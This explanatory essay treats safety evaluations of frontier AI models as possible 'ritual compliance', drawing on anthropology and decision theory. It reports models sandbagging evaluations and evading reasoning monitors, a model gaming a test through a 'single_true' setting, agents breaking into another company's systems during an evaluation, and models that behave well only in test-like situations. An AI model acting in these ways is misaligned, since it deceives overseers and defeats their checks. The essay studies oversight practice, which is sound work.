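# Ritual compliance in AI safety evaluation: procedures carried out by rote that no longer inform decisions

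## What ritual compliance is and how AI developers check their models

Ritual compliance means carrying out a procedure as written without gaining the understanding or informing the decision it was designed for. The procedure still changes the official status of whatever it is applied to. In AI safety, the procedure is usually an evaluation, which is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, and the status is typically permission to release the model. A developer can run all the tests on its list and collect the signatures it needs without anyone on its staff learning more about the model's dangers.

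Developers only began to publish policies on testing for severe risks in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the twelve policies. A release from September 2026 shows how the parts of the procedures fit together, in a case where the most important tests served their purpose.

### From test to release: GPT-6 Astra

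Well before OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it had committed to a safety framework, a published policy that links evaluations to safeguards and release decisions. The framework contains two thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which OpenAI has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

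No instrument measures that directly, so OpenAI ran proxy tests. Developers describe such tests and their results in a system card, a report published with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins its cybersecurity results with ExploitBench, a public test that uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. The model gets five attempts at each flaw, and a grading program checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. If any attempt achieves the last of these, the model gets full marks for that flaw. Otherwise its mark is the number of different signs found across the five attempts, divided by 16. The final score is the average mark over all the flaws. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried.

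A developer working through a checklist could have stopped at the perfect score. But OpenAI's staff suspected contamination, meaning that Astra had already met these flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra received the description and patch for a flaw, failed to exploit it, then recalled a different historical flaw and broke in through that one. The score therefore reflected both skill and recall, in unknown proportions. OpenAI then built a second version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still succeeded far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported, which it could hardly have recalled.

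V8 is one component and the threshold concerns whole systems, so OpenAI's security experts also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system. Elicitation, the effort made during a test to bring out a model's best performance, matters here. The experts gave Astra web access, standard research tools and up to 64 sub-agents, but they could not offer it ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of the browser's sandbox. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the public version's protections and asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control in less than 12 hours.

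Third-party evaluators are bodies outside the developer that test its models or review its tests. One of them, the security firm Irregular, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, which seems somewhat at odds with OpenAI's own results. The threshold also refers to "many" hardened systems, not just one browser and one operating system. OpenAI weighed all this and classed Astra as Critical, which looks like a cautious judgement.

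Staff then wrote an internal report on the safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on it, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards sufficed for a public launch. OpenAI had already tightened the controls on the model inside the company once it thought that Astra might be Critical, and had delayed parts of development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. The test results were only part of the reason for the delay. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation.

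Other developers follow roughly this order, though some of their policies leave out steps. Of the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine set capability thresholds and nine state conditions for halting a deployment, but only seven state an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities. The final decision can also fall between releasing a model to everyone and withholding it. Anthropic released one model as Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and as Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, for vetted users only.

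### Three conditions

An evaluation process like this becomes ritual compliance when three things are true together:

1. People perform the procedure faithfully, as its authors wrote it.
2. Performing it changes the model's official status, for instance from "under review" to "cleared".
3. The result adds nothing to anyone's understanding of the model's safety, and it has no bearing on the decision.

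The last condition is the hard one to judge, because a test with unsurprising results is easily mistaken for one that can't inform decisions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, has a test that asks a model to help get dangerous DNA orders past the screening that synthesis companies use. Earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request before release, even with the separate filtering software switched off, so a busy reviewer might reasonably have called the test a formality. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) then found that an early version of the next model refused only 2.1% of the requests with the filters off. SecureBio had received the model on 26 October and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October. By 6 November it had an updated version, which refused all the requests, and the public release came on 17 November. With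 the filters on, every version had refused every request, so the danger lay in someone bypassing the filters or having permission to work without them. The test had been informative even when models refused every request, because a different result would have led to a different action, as it eventually did.

Part of the Astra card comes closer to ritual compliance. To decide whether Astra belonged at the High level in biology, OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory know-how. On one of them, 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's warning mark of 80%. But Astra had declined to answer many questions, and OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to be careful, which raised the score to 90%. On another test, Astra scored 45% even after this adjustment, below the mark of 54%. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway, as a precaution.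 It added that two of the four tests may be saturated, meaning that models score so high on them that the results no longer separate dangerous models from acceptable ones. The evidence that OpenAI said might change the classification came instead from studies of people working in real laboratories.

It is not obvious which scores on these four tests would have moved Astra out of the High category. That makes the tests doubtful on the third condition, but they are not a clear case of ritual compliance. OpenAI did learn that some of its tests were becoming less informative, said so publicly, and, if it erred, erred towards more protection. A procedure can be partly ritual without doing harm.

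### Four things that look similar

Ritual compliance is different from skipping a test. A developer that promises an evaluation and releases the model without it has broken its own rule, and anyone with access to the records can see that the evaluation is missing. Ritual compliance is harder to spot, largely because the records are complete.

Falsification also differs, because it requires a false report. In ritual compliance every number may be true. (Nor is each wrong number a falsified one: three weeks after the release OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions, having found that it had misconfigured the test.)

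Some organisations knowingly run a procedure for show, which people often call safetywashing. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, uses the word more narrowly, for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. Safetywashing in either sense involves someone who knows better, whereas in ritual compliance the engineer who runs the test and the executive who signs may both believe in it. Outsiders will often be unable to tell the two apart, because the difference lies in what the staff believed and the paperwork can be identical. The distinction still matters in practice, because exposing bad motives does not help when the staff acted in good faith.

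The remaining practice that can be mistaken for ritual compliance is a poor test that people run in good faith and learn from. OpenAI used a test in which the model sees five candidate proteins, all designed to attach to the same spot on a target, and has to pick out those that do. Exactly one does, but the model is not supposed to know that. OpenAI's staff analysed the transcripts and found that some interim versions of the model had inferred this from a software setting whose name contained "single_true". Astra itself scored 0%, far below the 30% warning mark, so a reviewer who looked only at the score would have missed the flaw. OpenAI retired the test and published the flaw, having learned more about both the test and the models.

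### Understanding a result and using it

The third condition joins two things that can come apart: whether people understand a result, and whether it informs the decision.

An automatic gate can inform a decision even when the people applying it don't understand the test behind it. Suppose a developer's rule bars the release of any model that scores above 50% on a certain test. The rule will stop a dangerous model even if the person applying it has no idea what the questions measure, provided that whoever designed the test knew what they were doing. Grey and Segerie describe similar "evaluation gates", which a model has to pass before its developer scales up further, and the policies of xAI and Magic rely on numerical benchmarks more than most. This is the best case for rote procedure, since it keeps the moods and deadlines of the people involved from affecting the decision. Its weakness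 is that the people applying the rule are in no position to notice when the test stops working.

The reverse also happens, when people understand a result and do nothing with it. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade the systems that monitor its written reasoning. The company released the model, on the grounds that these findings came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), complained that OpenAI did not seem to have any plan to fix this. The reviewers may have weighed the finding and judged the risk tolerable, or they may have noted it and carried on. It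 is hard for outsiders to tell which happened, because a system card reads much the same in both cases.

Developers sometimes deliberately exclude a result from the decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the evaluations that bear on each threshold under one heading and "additional informational assessments" under another.

| | The result informs the decision | The result does not inform the decision |
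|---|---|---|
| **People understand the result** | Working evaluation: OpenAI doubts a perfect score, tests further and classes Astra as Critical | Unused finding: staff know what the result means, and the decision would have been the same without it |
| **People do not understand the result** | Automatic gate: a score over a fixed line blocks release, whatever anyone makes of it | Ritual compliance, if people performed the procedure faithfully and it changed the model's status |

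"Ritual compliance" has no agreed definition in AI research. The ideas behind it come from anthropologists who study how rituals change a person's standing, organisation scholars who study the gap between formal policy and actual practice, and safety scientists who have seen safety work turn into paperwork in older industries.

### What rests on these procedures in late 2026

Developers now release models that they consider dangerous without safeguards. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology. It is also the first model the company has released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. The decision to release such a model depends on whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership judges this using an internal report, of which the public sees only a summary.

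The summaries have grown long, and some of their contents seem to be there for the record. Mowshowitz, who reads these cards closely for an audience, remarked that many items have to be included in case something goes wrong but look exactly as expected, and that he tries to skip them. His habit proves little about the tests behind those items, because a working test can produce an expected result, as the SecureBio case shows.

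Governments have started to build on the same procedures. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported for NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators, while questions remain about the state of the science and how independent the evaluators are.

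## How a ritual changes things without being understood

A definition that circulates online calls a ritual a repeated, structured sequence of actions that alters the state of a person, a group or an environment "regardless of conscious understanding". That would cover a release sign-off that nobody understood. The definition is attributed, without a page number, to Catherine Bell's *Ritual* (1997), a survey of more than a century of theories, but it fits poorly with Bell's argument there. Bell holds that "there is no clear and widely shared explanation of what constitutes ritual" and that scholars largely built the category. She prefers to ask what makes an activity more or less ritual-like, and she lists six features: formality, appeal to tradition, unvarying repetition, rules, sacred symbols and performance.

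Other scholars do define ritual, but they disagree. Laidlaw and Humphrey report in *Action*, a review of theories of ritual, that the anthropologist Roy Rappaport defined it by its form, as a more or less fixed sequence of formal acts and words that the performers did not wholly devise. Thomas Lawson and Robert McCauley, who borrow their methods from linguistics, deal only with rites that involve gods, which would exclude every safety test. Because these definitions conflict, they can't settle whether an evaluation is a ritual. But the theories offer several detailed accounts of how a procedure can change something even though the people performing it understand very little of it.

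### Changing a status by following the rules

In 1909 the ethnographer Arnold van Gennep described a pattern in ceremonies that move people from one social position to another, such as initiations and weddings. The ceremony separates people from their old position, keeps them in between for a while, and then brings them into the new one. Victor Turner, an anthropologist who worked among the Ndembu of Zambia, was most interested in the middle stage, when initiates are "betwixt and between" and the usual ranks do not apply. The person at the centre does not have to understand what is going on, as when a baby gains a new standing at its baptism.

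Often the change happens when someone says a particular sentence. The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that some sentences do things rather than describe them, and he called these performative utterances. When an officiant pronounces a couple married, the words marry them because they follow a convention about who may say what, and when. The effect is the same whether the officiant is distracted or deeply moved.

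Most of a ritual, though, consists of the actions that surround such a sentence, and the Indologist Frits Staal took the most extreme view of those. He studied a Vedic fire ritual in India and concluded that ritual is "pure activity, without meaning or goal". Staal argued that people performing a ritual care about following the rules exactly, whereas in ordinary life they care about results and so improvise. Many Brahman experts pronounce their mantras with great precision without knowing what they mean. People may attach meanings to a rite, as they may to rocks or trees, but the rite does not depend on them.

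Staal probably went too far. Poul Andersen, in a review of books on Daoist ritual in Shanghai, pointed out that participants' interpretations affect how performances form and change. Jones (2017), in *The meaninglessness of ritual*, replies that these interpretations rarely amount to a detailed critique, so Andersen refines Staal's point more than he refutes it. Either way, people can perform a rite correctly when none of them is thinking about its meaning, which is all the comparison with safety testing requires.

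Laidlaw and Humphrey reached a more careful version of the idea by studying worship in Jain temples in India. In ordinary life, what someone is doing depends on what they mean by it. A policeman who calls out to a skater that the ice is thin is giving a warning because he means to warn. When a woman in a Jain temple lifts a small lamp towards a statue, she might mean to light up the statue, offer it the lamp, or represent the light of the teacher's doctrine. As long as she has come to perform the rite, it makes no difference which of these she has in mind. She acts knowingly and on purpose, but her action counts as lamp worship because of rules that existed before she arrived, much as the rules of tennis define a serve.

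In Rappaport's theory, anyone who performs a rite publicly accepts the order behind it, whatever they privately believe and whether or not they live by it afterwards. The rite creates an obligation regardless of belief, so a groom with secret doubts has the same duties as any other husband. Rappaport did think that taking part makes people more likely to honour the obligation.

The anthropologist Maurice Bloch explained why people rarely object once a ritual is under way. He studied the ceremonial speeches of village elders among the Merina of Madagascar, which differ from everyday talk in loudness, intonation, vocabulary and order. This style leaves the speaker few things to say and the listeners almost no way to disagree. As Bloch put it, "You cannot argue with a song." Bell gives the example that any passer-by can interrupt a street preacher, but a listener who challenges an invited lecturer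 mid-talk becomes a heckler. Bloch also found that a single Merina ritual, the circumcision of boys, had lent authority to directly opposed messages at different times, and that its form had outlasted the reasons people gave for it.

### Why people trust and copy steps they cannot explain

These theories explain how an opaque procedure can take effect, but not why anyone would have confidence in it. In *Evaluating ritual efficacy*, Legare and Souza (2012) studied the sources of this confidence in Brazil using simpatias, household rituals for troubles ranging from asthma to infidelity. One ritual for finding a partner involves sticking a new knife into a banana tree four times at midnight on 12 June and catching the sap on folded white paper, where it is supposed to form the first letter of the partner's name. Nobody can say how this would work, so simpatias are useful for finding out what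 people base their confidence on when they have no mechanism to judge.

The researchers wrote pairs of simpatias that differed in one feature, such as the number of steps, and asked 80 adults in Belo Horizonte how far they agreed that each would work. Each person saw only one version from each pair. Three of the nine features they varied made a reliable difference: more repetition, more steps and a set time for the ritual. Edible ingredients and a set place, for example, did not. The researchers then tested new simpatias on 22 Brazilians who believed in such rituals and 68 American students who had not grown up with them.

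| Feature | Brazilian adults (80) | Brazilian believers (22) | US students (68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More repetition | 4.70 against 6.28 | 4.26 against 5.25 | 7.90 against 8.45 |
| More steps | 4.42 against 6.30 | 3.63 against 5.11 | 8.07 against 8.66 |
| Set time | 3.97 against 5.12 | 3.60 against 4.80 | No reliable difference |
| Religious icon | No reliable difference | 3.40 against 5.05 | 8.36 against 8.92 |

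*Average ratings from 1 to 10, where lower means more effective. The version with the feature comes first.*

The students plainly thought that simpatias do not work, yet they rated the longer and more repetitive ones as slightly more effective. Their ratings differed by only about half a point, which is barely statistically significant, so the evidence comes mainly from the Brazilian results. Legare and Souza suggest that people fall back on rules of thumb about cause and effect, such as that doing more of something has more effect. These rules usually work well, but they can mislead when someone has no other way to judge. In University of Texas at Austin's *Repetitious, time-intensive magical rituals considered more effective, study shows* (2012), Legare gives the example of a mechanic who says he inspected something five times, which leads the customer to overestimate his work. This is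 an illustration, not a finding, but an executive reading a safety report is in much the same position as the customer, because she may be unable to judge a test of virology skills but can easily see that there were a lot of tests.

Uncertainty may make this worse. The psychology society SPSP describes later experiments by the same pair in which people who had just worked with words related to randomness were more likely to rate simpatias as effective.

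Ritual handling may also change how people regard an object. In *Ritual Cognition*, Kapitány (2017) showed 474 adults videos of a man pouring drinks. In some videos he treated one glass ritually, for instance by waving a cloth at it without touching it and later bowing to it. In others he wiped the glass with the cloth and inspected it. The ritual treatment did not reliably affect whether viewers thought the drinks were the same. But it raised the odds that they would call one of them special, by a factor of 1.8 with two glasses and 2.7 with three, and roughly tripled the odds that they would choose the treated drink every time. Viewers saw the same drink with a new standing, much as happens when a model passes from "in testing" to "cleared". The result may not be robust, because Kapitány's more realistic versions, with children in two cultures and with adults, did not support the theory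 behind the first experiment.

There is firmer evidence that people copy useless steps and so keep them going. Psychologists call this over-imitation. Horner and Whiten first observed it when they showed three- and four-year-olds how to get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children copy even steps that visibly do nothing, while chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans drop any step they recognise as irrelevant. *The direct perception hypothesis* mentions a three-year-old who twisted a functionless pin 161 times. People do not seem to grow out of over-imitation. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* cites earlier studies in which adults copied useless tool actions more faithfully than preschool children did.

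Perhaps people in a laboratory copy everything because they assume that the experimenter wants them to. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, got round this by putting a transparent puzzle box among the games at Edinburgh Zoo. A researcher who was posing as a visitor slid back a bolt on top of the box, pushed a stick through the hole and struck a false ceiling several times, none of which helped. She then opened a door at the front and drew out the reward. Of 100 visitors who had watched her, 84 copied all or some of the useless steps. Of 121 who had not watched anyone, only 18 did any of them. Adults copied about as much as children, and nobody had realised that it was an experiment. (The researchers counted only visitors who got the reward out, so the figures leave out anyone who gave up.)

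Psychologists disagree about why people copy useless steps. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* describes one account, in which children mistake the useless steps for necessary ones. Whiten and colleagues discuss other accounts, in which people know the steps are unnecessary but think they are the proper way to use the box, or want to be like the person they are copying. An engineer who inherits a predecessor's safety tests might keep them all for any of these reasons. Keeping them all would often be sensible, since a newcomer can't tell which ones matter.

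Practice reduces the copying somewhat. Participants in *Face-to-face learning enhances the social transmission of information* performed 46% of the unnecessary actions on their first attempt at a puzzle box and 38% on their third. But someone with a puzzle box learns within a minute or so whether a shortcut works, while a team that drops a safety test may not learn for years, or ever, whether the test mattered.

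### A release sign-off, step by step

Suppose everyone at a developer faithfully follows a release process like the one OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, but nobody understands the evidence. The theories of ritual explain fairly well how the model still gets cleared.

The process starts with a separation, in which the company freezes one version of the model as a release candidate and hands it from the people who built it to the people who will test it. The model is now "in testing", which is van Gennep's middle stage. It is no longer a research project but not yet a product, and only approved staff may use it.

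An engineer then runs the tests that the safety framework names. The Jain lamp is the best comparison for this step. A run counts as the cybersecurity evaluation because the framework defines this test, run on this model, as that evaluation. Unless the framework also specifies how much effort is required, the run counts whether she spends three weeks trying to elicit the model's best performance or starts the script on a Friday afternoon and copies down the score on Monday. Under the policies that leave elicitation out, the two runs may look the same in the records.

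Next, staff put the results into a report with a standard template. A reviewer can easily question a number in it, but will find it harder to object that a test doesn't measure anything, because the template has no place for that objection and everyone is waiting for the launch. The reviewer can either let the point go or hold up the entire release, which is the choice Bloch's listeners face. The report's length may also reassure readers, just as extra steps reassured the people who rated simpatias.

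When the head of safety signs off on an evaluation, she publicly accepts the result, whatever she privately thinks. Colleagues who had doubts but took part without objecting have also accepted it to some extent. If the model later causes harm, it will be awkward for any of them to say they never believed in the tests.

An executive then declares that the safeguards are sufficient. This declaration clears the model, in Austin's sense, so that engineers may release it and salespeople may sell it. It also makes a claim about the world, and that claim may be false. Similarly, an umpire's call of "out" ends the batter's turn even if the umpire misjudged the ball. The executive's claim would have been better founded if she and her staff had understood the evidence, but the model would have been cleared either way.

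Finally, the model becomes one of the company's products, with a public name, a system card and customers. Staff who handled it warily last week may now relax, although the meeting did not change the model. If they relax because of tests that gave them almost no information, they have false assurance, meaning confidence in safety that the procedure did not justify.

### Where the comparison breaks down

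The account above relies mostly on theorists who play down meaning, and many anthropologists disagree with them. Clifford Geertz studied cockfights in Bali, which hardly change anyone's social rank and move little money. He argued that they let the Balinese make sense of their experience of status and pride, as "a story they tell themselves about themselves". Turner saw rites as ways of working through real conflicts, and thought they could help a society to change. On their view, a ritual that means nothing to its participants has decayed and should not be treated as typical. Using the term "ritual compliance" therefore means taking one side in an unresolved dispute.

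Religious people have often shared Geertz's concern. Some Jain teachers insist that worshippers learn a meaning for every action and sincerely intend it while they perform the rite. Laidlaw and Humphrey call this "meaning to mean" and observe that it is common in other religions, especially in their "protestant" forms. A developer would be applying much the same remedy if it made its engineers explain what each test was for before they ran it. The teachers' efforts also suggest that rites drift away from their meanings unless someone works to prevent it.

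A second objection is that rituals do useful work, and even an empty sign-off does some of it. Many teams learn from it on the same day that they may go ahead. It also attaches a name to the decision, and Rappaport's point about obligation applies here: other people can hold an executive to a responsibility she has publicly accepted, however little she understood. Rituals can steady people as well. Bell describes a Korean widow who is frightened of managing alone and takes charge of her life again with the help of a rite for her dead husband. This last benefit doesn't carry over well to safety review, because a reviewer ought to be calm only if the tests justify it.

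There is some reason to suspect that "ritual" is merely a disparaging word for other people's procedures. Bell shows how writers have used it to set themselves apart from "papist idolators" and "primitive magicians", and she warns that talk about ritual may reveal more about the speakers than about the people they describe. The accounting scholar Michael Power gave an argument for calling audits "rituals of verification", but it is easy to use the word without one. A rigorous laboratory test is also formal, repetitive and full of rules, so two rival engineers could each cite those features to call the other's tests ritual. Only the third condition for ritual compliance separates an empty test from a good one, and checking it requires evidence about whether the result could have taught anyone anything or affected the decision.

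The biggest difference between a ritual and an evaluation is that an evaluation should be able to fail because of what it finds. When a ritual fails, the cause is usually a fault in the performance. A wedding doesn't produce a marriage if the officiant has no authority to marry people or the couple never say the words, but it still works if the couple are badly suited. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, it found that the model helped with almost every request to get dangerous DNA past screening. That result came from the model, not from a mistake in the testing, and the model changed before release.

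A correctly performed wedding also makes the couple married, and there is no further fact to check. A sign-off clears a model but doesn't change how dangerous it is. Van Gennep and Austin can therefore fully explain the change of status, but they don't address whether the model should have been cleared.

Simpatias are a better match in this respect. People can perform a ritual against asthma without a mistake and still leave the patient wheezing, because performing it correctly doesn't guarantee the intended effect. The patient can usually tell whether the asthma has gone, but with a rare and serious danger from an AI model, the people who signed off may for a long time be able to judge only by how thorough the procedure looked.

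## When a test result carries information for a decision

How thorough a procedure looks is a poor guide to how much anyone can learn from it. Two better guides are the likelihood ratio, from probability theory, and the value of information, from decision theory. The likelihood ratio measures how far a result should move someone's belief, and the value of information measures how much seeing the result first improves a decision. A test result can move belief a fair amount and still not improve the decision.

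In an invented example, one new model in ten is dangerous, and nobody can tell which. Releasing a safe model is worth +10 in some agreed unit, releasing a dangerous one is worth −100, and holding a model back is worth 0. Without a test, releasing a model is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 on average, so the developer does better by holding every model back.

### How far a pass should move belief

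Suppose 95% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones pass a developer's test. The likelihood ratio of a pass is the chance that a dangerous model passes divided by the chance that a safe one does, here 0.30 / 0.95, or about 0.32. If the ratio were 1, a pass would not be evidence either way. Below 1, a pass is evidence of safety, and that evidence gets stronger as the ratio approaches 0.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the result by the likelihood ratio to give the odds after it. The odds of danger start at 1 to 9, a 10% chance. After a pass they are 0.32 to 9, a 3.4% chance. A fail has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.05 = 14, which raises the chance of danger from 10% to 61%.

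How far a pass should move a reasonable person's belief therefore depends on both how often unsafe models pass and how often acceptable ones do. Either rate alone can mislead. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes this point about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Suppose that a team's attacks succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the attacks then fail against a new model, that is decent evidence of safety, because they fail against unsafe models only 0.11 times as often as against acceptable ones. If the attacks succeed against 90% of both kinds, their failure against a new model is no evidence of safety, although the team can still quote the same 90% success rate against unsafe models.

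Kaur also shows that a clean result on a long list of prompts can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how often the unsafe model misbehaves. Suppose 520 prompts, the length of a public test called AdvBench, are used to distinguish an unsafe model from one that misbehaves half as often. If the unsafe model misbehaves on 1 prompt in 100, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.07, which is strong evidence for the safer model. If it misbehaves on 1 in 1,000, the ratio is (0.999 / 0.9995)^520, or 0.77, and even the unsafe model would produce a clean result 59% of the time. The reports would look identical in both cases, and nobody has measured the real rates well, as Kaur points out, though catastrophic behaviour is presumably rare.

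### What a result is worth to a decision

The likelihood ratio leaves out what anyone does with the result. For that, decision theorists use the value of information, which *The Value of Information and Control*, a textbook chapter, defines by comparing two versions of the same decision. For a single choice it comes to this:

*value of information = expected value of the best action chosen after seeing the result − expected value of the best action chosen without it*

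In the example, the second term is 0, because without the test the best choice is to hold the model back. The first term averages the value of the best choice after each result. After a fail, the developer should hold the model back, which is worth 0. After a pass, release is worth 0.9661 × 10 − 0.0339 × 100 = 6.27, so the developer should release it. Models pass 88.5% of the time (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30), so the test is worth 0.885 × 6.27 = 5.55 per model. A perfect test would be worth 9, the maximum for any test.

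The test's value drops to zero if safe and dangerous models are equally likely to pass. If 95% of each pass, a model's chance of being dangerous stays at 10% whether it passes or fails, so the developer should keep holding back every model.

The test's value for the decision also drops to zero if every result leads to the same action, even when the result depends on whether the model is dangerous. Suppose that 95% of safe models and 90% of dangerous ones pass. A pass lowers the chance of danger from 10% to 9.5%. But release is the better choice only when that chance is below 1 in 11, or about 9.1%, so the developer should hold the model whether it passes or fails.

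A good test can lose its value in the same way when the stakes rise. If releasing a dangerous model cost 1,000 instead of 100, release would be justified only below a 1% chance of danger, and the 3.4% left after a pass on the original test would be too high. The developer would need a model to pass three such tests whose mistakes were independent, which is hard to achieve when the same team wrote them. Kaur's general rule is that the likelihood ratio must be no higher than 1 / (L × O) to justify release, where O is the prior odds of danger and L is the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of a needless delay. A regulator who sets L at 100 and starts from even odds needs a ratio of 0.01. If the unsafe model is again compared with one that misbehaves half as often, reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts when the unsafe model misbehaves on 1 in 100, and 92,097 when it misbehaves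 on 1 in 10,000.

All this depends on which decision the test is for, so *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to settle that before they build anything.

### How a test can do worse than no test

Free information should never make a decision worse. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out a proof of this that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, and reports that Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s. Someone who sees the result before choosing can pick the best action for each possible result. They can still pick the same action whatever the result, so the informed choice is at least as good as the uninformed one.

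Yet suppose the developer runs the empty test, which 95% of both kinds pass, and releases every model that passes. Dangerous models make up a tenth of those released, as they would without a test, and the average result is 0.95 × −1 = −0.95. Without the test, the developer would have held everything back and scored 0. This doesn't contradict the proof, which, as Skyrms points out, assumes that the decider updates correctly on the result and then chooses the best action. This developer does neither, and the false assurance of a pass leads it to release models it would otherwise have held back.

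If the developer runs the original test but releases every model anyway, the average result is −1. This is slightly worse than with the empty test, because the empty test holds back one model in twenty at random.

| What the developer does | Chance that a released model is dangerous | Average value per model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs no test, holds everything | Releases none | 0 |
| Runs no test, releases everything | 10% | −1 |
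| Runs the good test, releases on a pass | 3.4% | 5.55 |
| Runs the empty test, releases on a pass | 10% | −0.95 |
| Runs the good test, releases everything | 10% | −1 |

In the example, the developer holds a model by default, so all the test's value comes from passes. Many real developers expect to release, which means that only a fail would change their decision. If only one model in twenty were dangerous, releasing everything would be worth 4.5, and the good test would raise that to about 7.5. Around 92% of models would pass, so most runs would not change the decision. SecureBio's DNA-screening test was similar for as long as each new OpenAI model refused every request.

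Skyrms also mentions the assumption that a test doesn't change the object being tested. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry for later use, but he tests it by lighting it, which uses it up. AI evaluations don't usually use up the model, but they can cause other damage. During one OpenAI evaluation, the company's agents broke into another company's systems.

### Would the conclusion have been different if it were false?

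Philosophers use a similar standard that doesn't involve payoffs and mostly doesn't involve priors. In epistemology, a judgement is sensitive if the person would not have made it had it been false. Gardiner and Zaharatos (2022), in *The safe, the sensitive, and the severely tested*, illustrate this with a prison yard where 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard. The officials pick one prisoner, Ryan, and convict him because 99% of the prisoners were guilty. The verdict is very probably right, but it is not sensitive, because the officials would have convicted Ryan on the same evidence if he had been the one who refused to join in. A developer reasons the same way if it clears a new model because nearly all its earlier models turned out fine.

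Philosophers usually state sensitivity as all or nothing, but the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has a version that comes in degrees. For her, a claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the claim been false. When a method is practically guaranteed to find agreement, she calls the outcome "bad evidence, no test". Gardiner and Zaharatos give the example of a maths exam that awards full marks for writing your name. They also describe a wrestler who hopes she has gained less than five pounds while travelling. Checking that her jeans still fit hardly tests this, since she could have put on muscle without outgrowing them. A set of scales tests it well, and a second set tests it better.

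Severity depends on the claim as well as the test. In another of their examples, a manufacturer compares 30 modified refrigerators with 30 ordinary ones and finds a statistically significant saving in energy. But the modification only pays for itself if it saves at least 0.5 kilowatts, and the claim that it saves that much has a severity of only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can make the same mistake with safety tests. When a model scores low, the test might be a severe test of the claim that the model can't answer certain virology questions, but barely test the claim that it can't help someone make a weapon.

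In *Sensitivity and Severity*, Mayo (2023) accepts much of this reading but adds that a good method must also let true claims pass. A test that fails every model catches all the dangerous ones, but it is as uninformative as one that passes every model. Mayo also refuses to assign probabilities to claims, so she would not use the 3.4% figure.

Mayo's disagreement with the Bayesians matters most when someone has gone looking for a good result. In her example, Scott Harkonen found no significant benefit from a lung-disease treatment on ten measures, then searched the data until he found a subgroup of patients who seemed to benefit. A likelihood ratio for that subgroup favours the treatment and does not account for the search.

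Developers can do something similar by adjusting a model and retesting it until it passes. Suppose, in the worked example, that the adjustments don't affect the danger and that the attempts are independent. A dangerous model passes on the first attempt 30% of the time, within three attempts 66% of the time, and within seven 92% of the time. By then almost every safe model has passed too, and releasing whatever eventually passes is slightly worse than holding everything back. A Bayesian can correct for this by using the whole record. Two fails followed by a pass leave an 87% chance of danger, but a reader who hears only about the pass would calculate 3.4%. In practice, a good adjustment often does remove the danger, but the final pass is weak evidence that it has.

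### The same question about a system card

After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a critic asked whether a company that had released a deceptive model, wrongly believing it had checked enough, would have published much the same system card. The critic suspected that Anthropic had run the same evaluations on successive versions of the model and kept training it until it passed most of them. That process could produce a safe model, but it could also produce one that recognises the tests or behaves well only in situations resembling them.

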